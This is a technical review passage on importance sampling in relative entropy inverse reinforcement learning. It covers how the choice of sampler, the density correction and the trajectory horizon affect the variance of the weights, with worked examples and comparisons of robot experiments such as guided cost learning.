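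Some recent work avoids a fixed sample. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned from a single expert trajectory on simulated control tasks, including mountain car and three walking or running robots. Its comparison trajectories came from a controller that maximised the current learned reward. Guided cost learning, which its developers compared with the relative entropy method on a real robot, works similarly. Success with this approach is weak evidence that a learner limited to old recordings would also succeed.

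### A correction that the tests barely used

In principle, the correction U/π lets the relative entropy method use trajectories from any known sampling policy, but the main experiments hardly tested this. In the racetrack and gridworld tasks, the sampling policy was uniform, so the correction had no effect if the baseline was uniform too.

Boularias and colleagues don't specify the baseline in their experiments. The most natural reading is that it was uniform, since that makes their method equivalent to the maximum entropy method they compared it with. They also don't specify the sampling policy for the ball-in-a-cup task, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the correction had any effect.

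The table tennis study shows that reweighting recordings of people can produce a useful reward. But it uses a uniform reference and no sampling probabilities, so it doesn't test whether one can correct for how those people chose their shots. Klein's version of the algorithm also omits U/π, which is reasonable for random trajectories of equal length and a uniform baseline but again leaves the correction untested.

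The comparison by Herman and colleagues is the exception, because they simulated trajectories from an estimate of the expert's own policy, which was far from uniform. They expected these trajectories to be more meaningful than ones generated by random actions and to give better reward estimates.

With a uniform baseline, the correction would have had a large effect. The agent had five actions, so the baseline probability of each is 0.2. Suppose the estimated policy picks the expert's usual action with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.05. The correction is then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the usual action and 0.2/0.05 = 4 for any other. The correction alone would give a simulated trajectory with one unusual action 16 times the weight of a trajectory with none.

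Herman and colleagues don't specify their baseline. If they also used the estimated expert policy as the baseline, the correction would be 1, but the reward would measure how the expert differs from a close copy. The reward's weights would be near zero, and a policy computed from them would predict the expert's behaviour poorly. They found that the relative entropy method did worse than the causal entropy method, which could be due to random outcomes, uneven importance weights or an unsuitable baseline.

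## Choosing the policy that supplies the samples

The relative entropy method accepts trajectories from any policy with known action probabilities, as long as that policy can produce every trajectory the baseline can. The choice of policy would not affect the learned reward if samples were unlimited, but with only a few hundred or a few thousand, the method may work with one policy and fail with another.

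### The ideal sampler

For estimating the partition function Z(θ), the ideal sampler is the model distribution P itself. Take the two-action example with four steps, a baseline that picks A half the time and an expert who picks it 75% of the time. At the correct θ, a sampling policy that also picks A 75% of the time gives a trajectory with m A's the weight

(0.5/0.75)^m × (0.5/0.25)^(4−m) × 3^m = 16.

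Every trajectory has the same weight, Z, so a single trajectory would give the exact answer. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (Owen, 2025) states the general rule that ordinary importance sampling has zero variance when the sampling density is proportional to the function being summed, if that function is never negative.

The learner can't use this sampler, because P depends on the θ it is trying to find. P also changes during learning, starting at the baseline and moving towards matching the expert's feature counts. The same set of trajectories has to be used for the whole search, but its accuracy matters most near the end, because the sampled problem is concave and only its maximum determines the answer. When outcomes are random, there is also no policy that produces P exactly.

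The best sampling density for estimating the gradient is different, because the gradient depends on a self-normalised average of the feature counts and not on Z alone. For one feature, Owen gives the best density as proportional to P(τ)|f(τ) − μ|, where μ is the true average under P. This density oversamples trajectories with unusually high or low counts, but the estimate still has some variance. With several features, the density that minimises the total variance uses the length of the vector f(τ) − μ instead of the absolute value.

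The large-sample variance formula shows how much the choice matters in the example. The table gives the number of trajectories that estimate the average number of A's as precisely as 100 draws from P:

| Sampler | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|
| Picks A 50% of the time (the baseline) | 234 |
| Picks A 71% of the time | 95 |
| Picks A 75% of the time (P itself) | 100 |
| Picks A 90% of the time | 651 |
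| A coin toss chooses the 50% or the 90% policy for each trajectory | 75 |
| The ideal density for the gradient | 53 |

The best single policy is slightly more random than the expert. A policy that exaggerates the expert's preference is far worse than a random one. Trajectories with only one A make up 4.7% of P but 0.36% of the 90% policy's output, so each one sampled needs a weight of 13. Mixing two poor samplers works better than drawing from P because the mixture supplies both high and low counts of A. *Optimality in importance sampling* (Llorente and Martino, 2025) makes the general point that a well-chosen sampler can work better than drawing from the target distribution itself.

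### Acting at random

A uniform random policy needs no demonstrations or model. Its action probabilities are known exactly, and in principle it can produce any sequence of actions. However, the environment has to tolerate random actions.

The most common problem is that the samples rarely include interesting behaviour. Random torques on a robot arm mostly make it tremble near where it started. In some tests in *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) used a similar sampler, a controller that explored at random around the initial state. Such samples can show that the expert moves towards the goal, but they show little about what separates placing a plate gently from placing it clumsily.

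### Perturbing the demonstrations

Another approach, used by path integral methods, is to start from what the expert did and add noise. These methods are named after a branch of control theory that finds good actions by averaging over many noisy paths. They work with a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed.

Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, tested the idea on a simulated point mass moving from one corner of a square to the other. They had one demonstration, the best trajectory for a cost whose six weights had to be recovered. They described its shape with ten parameters and generated a set of 50 trajectories by adding random noise to those parameters. They then fitted the weights to make the demonstration as probable as possible among the trajectories in the set. After each fit, they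 computed the best trajectory for the current cost, added it to the set and fitted again. The estimate improved over about 45 rounds, but they called the results preliminary and did not compare the method with any other.

*Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) applied a path integral method to robot grasping and manipulation. The method requires only that each demonstration be locally optimal, meaning better than similar movements. This assumption is weaker than global optimality and sensible for people, who may never have considered a completely different way of doing the task.

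Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, used the same method to predict how people reach for objects while sharing a workspace. Their model of the body had 23 joint coordinates and each movement had 100 points in time, so a trajectory consisted of 2,300 numbers. Adding independent noise to each number would have made the movements shake violently, so they drew samples from a Gaussian distribution centred on each demonstration, with a covariance that favours smooth deviations. Nearly every sample was then a plausible reach, and they needed far fewer samples than a random search would.

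This approach is less convenient without a model, because someone then has to run each perturbed movement on the real system to find out what it does. Mainprice and colleagues had only motion-capture recordings of people, so they ignored forces and assumed that every transition was known and deterministic.

Local samples also provide no information about distant alternatives. If every demonstration passes to the left of a table, small perturbations will too, and the learner can't tell whether the expert dislikes the right-hand route or had no reason to take it. Mainprice and colleagues discarded samples that hit an obstacle or the other person, so the learner couldn't use those samples to learn a penalty for collisions. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, raises the same objection to samples that stay close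 to the observed movements.

### Leaving out the density correction

The path integral methods weight each sampled trajectory in proportion to exp(θ·f(τ)), without dividing by its probability under the sampler. Omitting that division changes what the learner estimates.

Let q(τ) be the density that produced the samples. Without the correction, the average of exp(θ·f(τ)) over the samples approaches the sum of q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) over all trajectories. The learner is therefore fitting

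P(τ | θ) = q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

which is the relative entropy model with q as its baseline. Nobody has to decide this, and nothing in the output reveals it. Treating recorded novices as the baseline has the same mathematical effect, but novices are at least a meaningful comparison. Here the baseline is a cloud of noise around the expert's own movements.

A small example shows the damage. Suppose an expert's hand deviates from a straight line by a distance x, which has a Gaussian distribution with variance v, and the reward is −½wx². With a uniform baseline the correct weight is w = 1/v. If the samples come from a Gaussian with variance s² around the same line, and the learner omits the correction, it finds

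w = 1/v − 1/s².

If the samples have twice the expert's standard deviation, the learned weight is 75% of the correct one. If the standard deviations are equal, the learned weight is zero. If the samples have a smaller standard deviation than the expert, the weight is negative, and the learned reward is higher when the hand strays. The result therefore depends on the samples' noise level, which someone probably picked for convenience.

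It is harder to learn weights for features that change in proportion to the perturbation. If the samples lie symmetrically around one demonstration, the hand's average height in the samples equals its height in the demonstration, apart from random variation. A height feature used alone then gets no weight, however strongly the expert prefers a high path.

Mainprice and colleagues present the fixed sampling distribution as an advantage, a "prior" on how people move that makes the method less short-sighted. This is defensible, since human reaching is smooth. The learned cost is then a correction to that prior and should be used together with it. Their planner also makes smooth perturbations, but around its own current solution, so planning lacks the pull towards the demonstration that was present during learning.

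### Fitting a controller, and mixing sources

A learner can keep its samples close to the expert's trajectories and still apply the importance-weight correction if it can compute the sampler's density. Finn and colleagues did this by fitting a controller to the demonstrations. The controller followed the average demonstrated movement, with more noise where the demonstrations varied more. Herman and colleagues similarly simulated trajectories from an estimated expert policy.

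Using such a controller requires enough demonstrations to estimate their spread, and permission to run it on the real system. Its trajectories cover a band around the average movement. If half the demonstrations pass to the left of a post and half to the right, the average may run into the post.

A band that is too wide is much safer than one that is too narrow. In the straight-line example, a corrected sampler with twice the expert's standard deviation keeps an effective sample size of about 66%, while one with half the expert's variance or less gives importance weights with infinite variance. The estimate may then look stable for a long time and jump when the sampler draws a rare sample from the edge of the band. Controllers fitted to a handful of careful demonstrations can easily be too narrow.

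Combining several sources reduces this risk. If k policies each supplied the same number of trajectories, the learner replaces π(τ) in the weight with the average

(1/k) Σ π_κ(τ), summed over the k policies.

When the policies supply unequal numbers of trajectories, each policy's weight is its share of the total. The dynamics still cancel because every policy acted in the same environment.

Averaging the two policies' densities greatly reduces the number of trajectories needed. In the table above, the mixture of the 50% and 90% policies needed 75. If the learner instead divides each trajectory's weight by its probability under only the policy that produced it, the number rises to 443. A trajectory of four A's from the random policy would then count 5.1 times, because that policy rarely produces one. With the averaged density it counts 0.88 times, because the other policy often produces them.

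Including the baseline policy among the sources also limits one factor of the importance weight. If the baseline supplies a fraction α of the trajectories, U(τ)/π(τ) cannot exceed 1/α, so it is at most 2 when half the trajectories come from the baseline. The other factor, exp(θ·f(τ)), has no such limit. The method also needs the probability of each trajectory under the policies that did not produce it, which is easy to compute when the sources are logged controllers but difficult when they are people.

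### Guided cost learning

All these samplers are fixed before learning starts. Guided cost learning, the method Finn and colleagues proposed, changes the sampler as the reward changes:

1. Start with a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run it on the system a few times and add the trajectories to the stock.
3. Update the cost using the whole stock, with the averaged density of all the controllers so far.
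4. Fit a simple local model of the dynamics to the latest trajectories, use it to improve the controller under the current cost, and return to step 2.

The fourth step limits how far, in relative entropy, the controller may move in one round, because the local model is accurate only near the recent data. It also rewards the controller for staying random. With that term, the best controller for a cost c(τ) produces trajectories with probability proportional to exp(−c(τ)), which makes it the ideal sampler for estimating Z. The procedure returns a cost and a controller that already performs the task.

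Finn and colleagues' method differs from the relative entropy method in two details. First, they write the model distribution as exp(−c(τ))/Z, with no factor for the dynamics, but their sampling density covers the whole trajectory, including transitions. The dynamics therefore don't cancel in the importance weights as printed. Second, they add the demonstrations to the samples to keep the objective from becoming unbounded. Because the density that generated the demonstrations is unknown, they estimate it by fitting a Gaussian to them.

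They tested this approximation, and the importance weights generally, on a point-mass problem for which they knew the correct answer. They drew 40 demonstrations, all ending at the origin, from four known Gaussian distributions. When the weights used the true densities of the demonstrations, the relative entropy between the learned and true trajectory distributions, summed over 100 time steps, was 230.66. With estimated densities it was 272.71, about 18% higher, so the approximation did little harm in this simple system.

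Dropping the weights gave roughly the right average movement but far too much variance. The formula w = 1/v − 1/s² predicts an error in this direction, because a penalty that is too weak lets the controller's movements spread out. If the current controller supplied all the samples, s² would equal the controller's own variance, 1/w, and the formula would give w = 1/(2v). The controller would then have twice the expert's variance. Finn and colleagues conclude that omitting the weights makes the estimate inconsistent. They are right for the uniform baseline they had in mind, but the same estimate would be consistent for a model that explicitly used the sampler as its baseline.

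Removing the reward for randomness caused the opposite error. The average was again about right, but the variance was zero.

### What the robot comparison measured

Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with the relative entropy method and the path integral method on three simulated tasks: steering around obstacles, reaching with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg into a hole with a seven-joint arm. The two older methods received either random samples or samples from a controller fitted to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning could generally handle harder tasks. Giving the older methods more samples generally didn't help, which Finn and colleagues attribute to the samples all coming from the same distribution.

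This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, Block and Shetty (2026) prove that a finite number of samples is enough to estimate Z to any chosen accuracy, as long as the sampler can produce everything the target can. The number depends on how much of the target's probability lies where the sampler's is far lower. For a peg and a hole, it may be so large that going from tens of samples to hundreds would make no visible difference. But a neural network trained on the samples can also fail in ways that better estimates of Z would not fix.

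The relative entropy method had done better than the path integral method in simulation, so Finn and colleagues used it on a real robot. In the first task, the robot had to place a plate in a specific slot in a dish rack without breaking it. In the second, it had to pour 15 almonds from one cup into another, and the success rate was the percentage of almonds that landed in the target cup. People provided the demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand, and both methods began with a controller fitted to those demonstrations.

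| Task | Relative entropy | Guided cost learning, its own controller | Guided cost learning, new controller for the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The two methods used similar numbers of samples to learn the cost on the dish task, 100 for the relative entropy method and 90 for guided cost learning. On the pouring task, which had two positions of the target cup, the relative entropy method used 150 samples for each position, while guided cost learning used 75 for one and 130 for the other.

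The last column matters most if the goal is a reward. The relative entropy method produces only a reward, so its scores come from a controller trained afterwards. When Finn and colleagues' method is scored the same way, its pouring result falls from 84.7% to 34%, which is much closer to the relative entropy method's 10%. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that their learned costs explain the demonstrations only locally on such tasks, and they suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost.

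The comparison also changed more than the sampler. Both methods learned neural network costs from raw positions and velocities, and in the pouring task from camera features too. The relative entropy method was designed for linear rewards and loses its guarantee of concavity with a neural network. Finn and colleagues had to extend it to this setting themselves, so its score is for their extension rather than the method as originally proposed. They also tried a simpler cost on the pouring task, but both methods scored 0%, so that test can't show which sampler is better.

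Guided cost learning could also interact with the test task as it learned. When its cost was wrong for the new cup position, running the next controller exposed the mistake, and the next update could correct it. The older method's samples stayed the same as its cost changed. This interaction is the intended advantage of guided cost learning, but someone with only a fixed archive of trajectories can't use it. For that person, the results are a reason for caution about combining flexible costs with small samples around the demonstrations. Testing both kinds of sampler with hand-designed features would have shown how much of the gap came from sampling.

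Later methods kept the alternation but changed the sampler. Kurzer and colleagues' driving planner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(cQ), where Q is the action's estimated long-run reward and c is a constant they set by experiment. This approximates the ideal sampler, but if c is too large, it becomes the overconfident policy in the earlier table. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* updates the sampler after every new observation of the expert instead of waiting for a batch. In language-model reasoning, *rePIRL* (2026) draws solutions from a policy that is not yet optimal and corrects for this with importance weights, so it doesn't have to solve for the best policy at every update. Adversarial methods use a similar alternation that includes training a classifier.

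### Samples from an optimal-control solver

A solver can supply the trajectories if a model of the system is available. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) start with cost weights near zero and compute the best trajectory for them. They adjust the weights to make the demonstration more probable than that trajectory, then solve again. They accept the step only if the new trajectory is closer to the demonstration, in features or in cost. Otherwise they shrink the step and retry.

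Their main objection to local sampling is that it provides too few informative failures. In their robot simulation, an arm had to reach a target among four boxes. Small perturbations of a successful reach never went through the boxes, but the solver's early trajectories did, because the first cost estimates sent the arm straight at the target. The learner learned from these collisions what to penalise.

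Mehrdad and colleagues compared their method with Aghasadeghi and Bretl's and with a 2010 version of the path integral method that used only its initial local samples. The scores below are trajectory costs under the true cost function, in units of 10,000, so lower is better:

| Method | Trajectories used | Original task | Boxes and target moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal observations | 14 | 8.6 | 365 |
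| Aghasadeghi and Bretl | 55 | 8.9 | 394 |
| Path integral, local samples only | 20 | 323 (missed the target) | 380 (missed the target) |
| Planning with the true cost | – | 7.6 | 183 |

On the original task, the path integral method left too much weight on a term that pulled the arm back towards its starting position, and the arm hardly moved. The method also failed to reach the target in two of three point-mass tests. Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method failed in one, where too much weight on avoiding obstacles left the point mass stuck behind them.

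The second column of costs is less informative. An arm that missed the target scored better there than one that reached it, and the trajectory for the true cost hit the boxes. On the original task, the new method's cost was only about 3.5% lower than that of Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method, though the new method took 22 seconds instead of 51.

These results support the complaint about purely local samples, but with only 20 of them and one demonstration per task, they don't show that local sampling must fail. Mehrdad and colleagues also changed several things at once, and in one point-mass test, removing the step check and the penalty on large weights led to collisions even though the solver still supplied the samples. The weights they give individual trajectories are less new than they suggest. Each is algebraically the familiar factor exp(θ·f) relative to the demonstration, with no correction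 for how the solver chose the trajectory, so the solver's output is an unstated baseline here too.

*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to human movement, fitting seven cost terms to people's arm movements in a flat reaching task. Letting the weights vary over time reduced the error in reconstructing the movements by an average of 27% compared with the paper's baseline, and one set of time-varying weights predicted reaches accurately across people and postures. That improvement came from a more flexible cost, so it doesn't test the sampler. The solver also needs a model of the arm's motion, whereas Boularias and colleagues set out to do without one.

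## Why the weights become unreliable over long horizons

A sampling policy that works well for short episodes can fail for long ones. A trajectory's importance weight is a product with one factor per step, so a slight mismatch at each step compounds. With Z(θ) included, the weight is

ω(τ) = [U(τ) / π(τ)] × [exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)].

Averaged over the sampling distribution, ω is always 1. Its variance is therefore the average of ω², called the second moment, minus 1.

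### Two sources of variance

The correction U/π varies when the sampling policy and the baseline policy choose actions differently. The tilt exp(θ·f) varies when some recordings earn more reward than others. Variation in either factor can ruin the estimate on its own, but the two variations can also cancel each other out.

Suppose the baseline picks A half the time, the sampling policy 80% of the time and the expert 90% of the time. The correction multiplies the weight by 0.625 for each A and by 2.5 for each B. At the correct reward weight, θ = ln 9, the tilt favours A, and the combined factors are 1.125 for A and 0.5 for B. Over 50 steps, the second moment of the weight is about 5 × 10⁹ at θ = 0 but only 21 at θ = ln 9. Poor accuracy at the starting point, θ = 0, does little lasting harm because accuracy matters mainly near the final θ.

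The tilt can't cancel differences between the sampling policy and the baseline that the features don't capture. Suppose a walking robot also chooses which foot to lead with at each step. The sampling policy picks the left foot 80% of the time, the baseline picks it half the time, and no feature depends on the foot chosen. This choice alone multiplies the second moment of the weights by 1.56 at every step, whatever θ is. Over 50 steps that again comes to a factor of about 5 × 10⁹, even though the choice of foot has nothing to do with the reward.

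### How the second moment compounds

If the steps are independent, ω is a product of per-step ratios r₁, r₂, …, r_H, each with an average of 1. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

E[ω²] = E[r₁²] × E[r₂²] × … × E[r_H²].

Each term is 1 plus the variance of that step's ratio. If every step has the same variance v, the second moment is (1 + v)^H, which grows exponentially with the horizon H.

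In a real task, the state links each step to the next, but the second moment still grows exponentially if the mismatch persists. Suppose the average of r_t² is at least c, with c greater than 1, whatever happened before step t. Averaging over the steps one at a time, from last to first, then shows that the second moment is at least c^H.

The variance of ω is the chi-square divergence of the model distribution from the sampling distribution. Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* that it is even larger than the relative entropy and can be infinite. The variance also determines the effective sample size. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) show in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the usual formula, (Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j², estimates N / (1 + Var ω), which is N divided by the second moment of ω.

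Take an expert who picks A 90% of the time, with uniform samples and a uniform baseline. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B, so the second moment per step is

0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64.

For ten steps it is 1.64¹⁰ ≈ 141, so 1,000 recordings are worth about seven draws from P. For 50 steps it is about 5.5 × 10¹⁰, so it would take 55 billion recordings to match a single draw. A sampling policy closer to the expert helps enormously:

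| Sampling policy's probability of A | Second moment per step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 141 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.7 | 1.19 | 5.7 | 6,100 |
| 0.8 | 1.06 | 1.8 | 21 |

With continuous actions, each dimension of the action adds a factor too. In an example from Paczolay and colleagues, two Gaussian policies have the same mean but different standard deviations. If the target's standard deviation is 20% larger than the sampler's, their formula gives a second moment of 1.11 for a one-dimensional action. For a robot with seven joints that move independently, the second moment would reach about 1,900 after ten steps. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) describes the same loss of effective samples in physics as a curse of dimensionality that worsens with each independent coordinate.

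### How many trajectories are enough

The second moment can exaggerate the number of samples needed, because a few rare trajectories with huge weights may dominate it. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that the number needed is roughly exp(KL(P ‖ sampling distribution)), for both ordinary and self-normalised estimates.

For trajectories drawn from P, the average of ln ω is the relative entropy (KL), so a typical one is about exp(KL) times rarer among the recordings than under P. The second moment of ω equals the average of ω under P, which a few enormous values can pull far above its typical value.

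One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, which uses binomial distributions, is equivalent to the A/B problem. The relative entropy per step is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.368, so the rule gives about 40 trajectories for ten steps and about 10⁸ for 50. These numbers are much smaller than 141 and 5.5 × 10¹⁰, but they still grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The rule is also only approximate on a logarithmic scale. For 50 steps, ln ω has a standard deviation of about 4.7 under P, so the required number is uncertain by a factor of about 100 in either direction. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition instead of a range. In a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the estimate converges if and only if the weight of a trajectory drawn from the target, divided by the number of samples, tends to zero.

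The 50-step problem probably needs more than 10⁸ samples. Trajectories with 45 or more A's make up 62% of P, but 10⁸ uniform samples would usually contain none of them. With 5.5 × 10¹⁰ samples, the part of P that is usually missing falls to about 11%. The relative entropy rule therefore gives roughly the sample size at which the estimate starts to work, but good accuracy may require a sample size closer to the second moment.

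The number of samples needed also depends on which measure of error matters. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews bounds showing that a sample much larger than the second moment of the weights guarantees a small mean squared error for any bounded quantity. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the average absolute error may be moderate even when the second moment is infinite.

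### When a long horizon does no harm

If the baseline policy supplied the recordings, U/π is 1 and only the tilt matters. The second moment then simplifies to

E[ω²] = Z(2θ) / Z(θ)².

This formula depends on how much the total reward θ·f(τ) varies between recordings, and the number of steps doesn't appear in it. If the highest and lowest possible totals differ by R, neither the weights nor their second moment can exceed exp(R).

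Suppose the only reward comes at the end, for success or failure, and the baseline succeeds 20% of the time and the expert 90%. The second moment of the weights is then 0.9²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.8 ≈ 4.1 regardless of the episode's length, so 1,000 recordings give about as much information as 246 draws from P. But if accidental success is rarer in longer tasks, the second moment depends on the horizon through the baseline's success rate.

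Discounting also limits the tilt, because later rewards hardly change the total. With a reward of ln 9 for each A and a discount factor of 0.9, the second moment never exceeds about 45, however long the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is above 10¹⁶, too high to help in practice. Discounting does not limit the correction U/π, because the last action counts as much as the first.

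The racetrack test by Boularias and colleagues was a favourable case because its largest reward was for a single event and the correction U/π probably had no effect. Success there is weak evidence that the method would work on an equally long task with a reward at every step, or with a sampling policy far from the baseline.

### Why per-step weights don't carry over

The standard way to reduce this variance in policy evaluation is to weight the reward at step t only by the probability ratios up to that step. The later ratios can be dropped without changing the expected value, because the reward at step t can't depend on later actions and each later ratio averages 1 given what has happened so far. Early rewards then avoid most of the compounding.

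The relative entropy method can't drop the later factors, because they include the exponential of the rewards still to come. Given the state reached after step t, these factors average to β, the expected exponential of future reward, which usually differs between states.

Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms with equal probability under the baseline, then receives a reward of ln 9 in the first room and nothing in the second. Under P, it chooses the first room 90% of the time. A learner that drops the later factor would estimate this probability as 50%, because the choice of room earns no reward by itself.

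In the A/B example, dropping the later factors works because no action affects the rewards available later. Keeping only the current step's factor would hold the second moment at 1.64 for any horizon. But in most tasks actions have later effects, so the learner would have to estimate β, for example with a backward recursion.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) uses per-step weights in a related problem, where the reward is known and the task is to learn which states and actions an expert avoids. A neural network scores each state-action pair as allowed or forbidden, and the weight at each step is the pair's new score divided by its old one.

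Their derivation starts with the correct weight, the product of these ratios over the whole trajectory. It then averages the current step's ratio separately from the others, as if the steps were independent, and assumes that the partition function has barely changed since the samples were drawn. They justify the second assumption by limiting how much the network can change before they collect new samples. The room example shows that the first assumption can fail badly, although the resulting error should also be small if the scores have hardly changed.

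### Trading variance for bias

The learner can make the weights more even by changing them directly. The table compares three ways of doing so in the ten-step example at the correct θ. Each average is the value that estimate would converge to with unlimited data.

| Weights | Average number of A's | Effective sample size per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9.0 | 7 |
| Capped at 40 | 8.6 | 27 |
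| Ratio to a mixture | 8.0 | 76 |
| Square root | 7.5 | 107 |

Capping, also called truncation, reduces only the weights of trajectories with ten A's. The ratio to a mixture replaces P/Q with P/(αQ + (1 − α)P), where Q is the sampling distribution. With α = 0.9, as in the table, no weight can exceed 10. Taking the square root is a form of flattening, which raises every weight to a power η below 1.

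All three make the model seem to pick A less often than it does. The gradient is therefore still positive at the correct θ, and the learner overestimates the reward for A.

In this example, flattening the whole weight leaves the weights as uneven as before. When U = π, raising exp(θ·f) to the power η is the same as multiplying θ by η. Without a penalty, the learner compensates by making θ larger by a factor of 1/η. With square roots (η = 1/2), it would learn 2 ln 9 instead of ln 9.

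Flattening only the correction, by replacing U/π with (U/π)^η, makes more sense. This is equivalent to choosing a new baseline proportional to U^η π^(1−η), which lies part way between the intended baseline and the recorded behaviour. For the robot that habitually leads with its left foot, η = 0.5 reduces the second moment over 50 steps from 5 × 10⁹ to about 190. The bias is also easy to interpret, because the reward now measures departures from the new baseline.

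In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) combine flattening with a ratio to a mixture. They train reward models on comparisons between pairs of replies from a language model, and as the language model changes, they reweight the old comparisons to suit its current replies. They prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight, and acknowledge that flattening the weights reintroduces some bias.

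Their experiments used η = 0.001 and α = 0.9. Raising a ratio of a billion to the power 0.001 gives only about 1.02, so hardly any upward reweighting remains. The method still did well on a summarisation task, where a larger reward model acting as judge preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for standard training.

But the method also changed the penalty so that it kept the language model close to a different earlier version of itself. With that change alone, the model reached 67.5%, and with the full method but one fewer round of training, it reached 68.6%. These were single runs, so they are weak evidence that such flat weights correct much of the mismatch.

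Other remedies change the problem instead of the weights:

- **Shorter segments.** Cutting 50-step trajectories into ten-step pieces reduces the second moment from 5.5 × 10¹⁰ to 141. However, the learner can no longer connect an action with rewards more than a few steps later. The expert's pieces also start in states the expert reached and the novices' pieces in states the novices reached, so the starting probabilities no longer cancel. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that overlapping segments slightly undercount the final states. The last state of a 50-step trajectory falls in one ten-step segment, while a state in the middle falls in ten.
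- **Fewer features.** If the total reward has a roughly Gaussian spread with variance σ² across the recordings, the second moment is exp(σ²). Twenty independent features that each contribute a standard deviation of 0.5 give about 148, and three give about 2.1. If the expert cared about a feature that someone removed, the learner will credit its effect to any remaining features that vary with it.
- **A stronger L1 penalty.** In the ten-step example, a slack of one A lets the model stop at an average of 8 and reduces the second moment from 141 to 22. The learned weight falls from 2.20 to 1.39. This bias is easier to accept than most, because the slack states how far the model may be from the demonstrations.

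### Stopping when the divergence grows

Anwar and colleagues limit the variance by stopping updates early. They collect trajectories with the current policy, update the constraint network several times using weighted samples, and estimate the relative entropy between the old and new policies in both directions. When either estimate passes a threshold, they stop updating, train a new policy and collect new trajectories. In their tests on a simulated running robot, both the importance weights and the early stopping were important to the method's success.

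This evidence doesn't carry over directly to a fixed set of recordings, where stopping ends the learning. The reward is then biased towards zero, much as with a strong penalty, but the size of the bias depends on where the search started and the path it took. Anwar and colleagues leave learning from logged data alone to future work.

The same threshold also stops the model further from the expert's behavior when the horizon is longer. In the A/B example with uniform samples, the expert picks A 90% of the time over both ten and 50 steps. A limit of 2 on the relative entropy stops the ten-step model when it picks A about 80% of the time, and the 50-step model at about 64%.

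A learner can estimate the divergence as the relative entropy of its normalised weights from equal weights, but this estimate can't exceed ln N, where N is the number of recordings. With 1,000 recordings, the maximum is 6.9, while the true divergence in the 50-step example is 18.4. A rule that stops the search when the estimate reaches 10 would therefore never take effect.

### Detecting unreliable weights

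The effective sample size is the usual warning sign, and the learner should compute it at the final θ. When U = π, it always equals N at θ = 0, so a high value there is not evidence that the weights are reliable at the final θ. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* gives a variant that divides N by the exponential of the relative entropy between the normalised weights and equal weights. For the eight trajectories in the earlier worked example, this variant is 4.7, while the usual effective sample size is 3.4.

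A low effective sample size usually means the weights are unreliable, but a high one doesn't mean they are reliable. Elvira and colleagues show that the usual formula always gives a number between 1 and N, so it can't detect infinite variance. For 1,000 uniform trajectories of 50 steps in the A/B example, the true effective sample size is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, yet the formula gives at least 1. When Elvira and colleagues shifted a Gaussian sampler away from its target, the formula overestimated the true effective sample size in every case, by more as the mismatch grew.

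The formula also does not account for what the trajectories contain. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) notes that a large value only shows that the weights are not strongly concentrated. Several samplers may cover the same region and still produce well-balanced weights. Similarly, 100 recordings of nearly the same novice game could be counted as 100 useful samples.

The most misleading case is a set that lacks the trajectories with the largest weights. In the ten-step example, a uniform policy produces ten A's once in 1,024 trajectories, while the expert does so 35% of the time. The results for 1,000 recordings, with the other trajectories in their expected proportions, depend heavily on how many all-A trajectories the set contains:

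| Trajectories with ten A's | Estimated average at θ = ln 9 | Effective sample size | Largest share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 26 | 6% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 7 | 35% |
| 2 | 9.3 | 7 | 26% |

The set with no such trajectory gives the least accurate estimate, even though it has the highest effective sample size. Adding the missing trajectory corrects the average but reduces the effective sample size by almost three-quarters.

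Chatterjee and Diaconis found a similar problem with estimating the variance from the samples. They prove that, however hard the problem is, a test based on the estimated variance will probably pass by the time the sample reaches a size that depends only on the chosen tolerance. They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples and checking that the average is below a threshold such as 1%. All three sets in the table fail that test.

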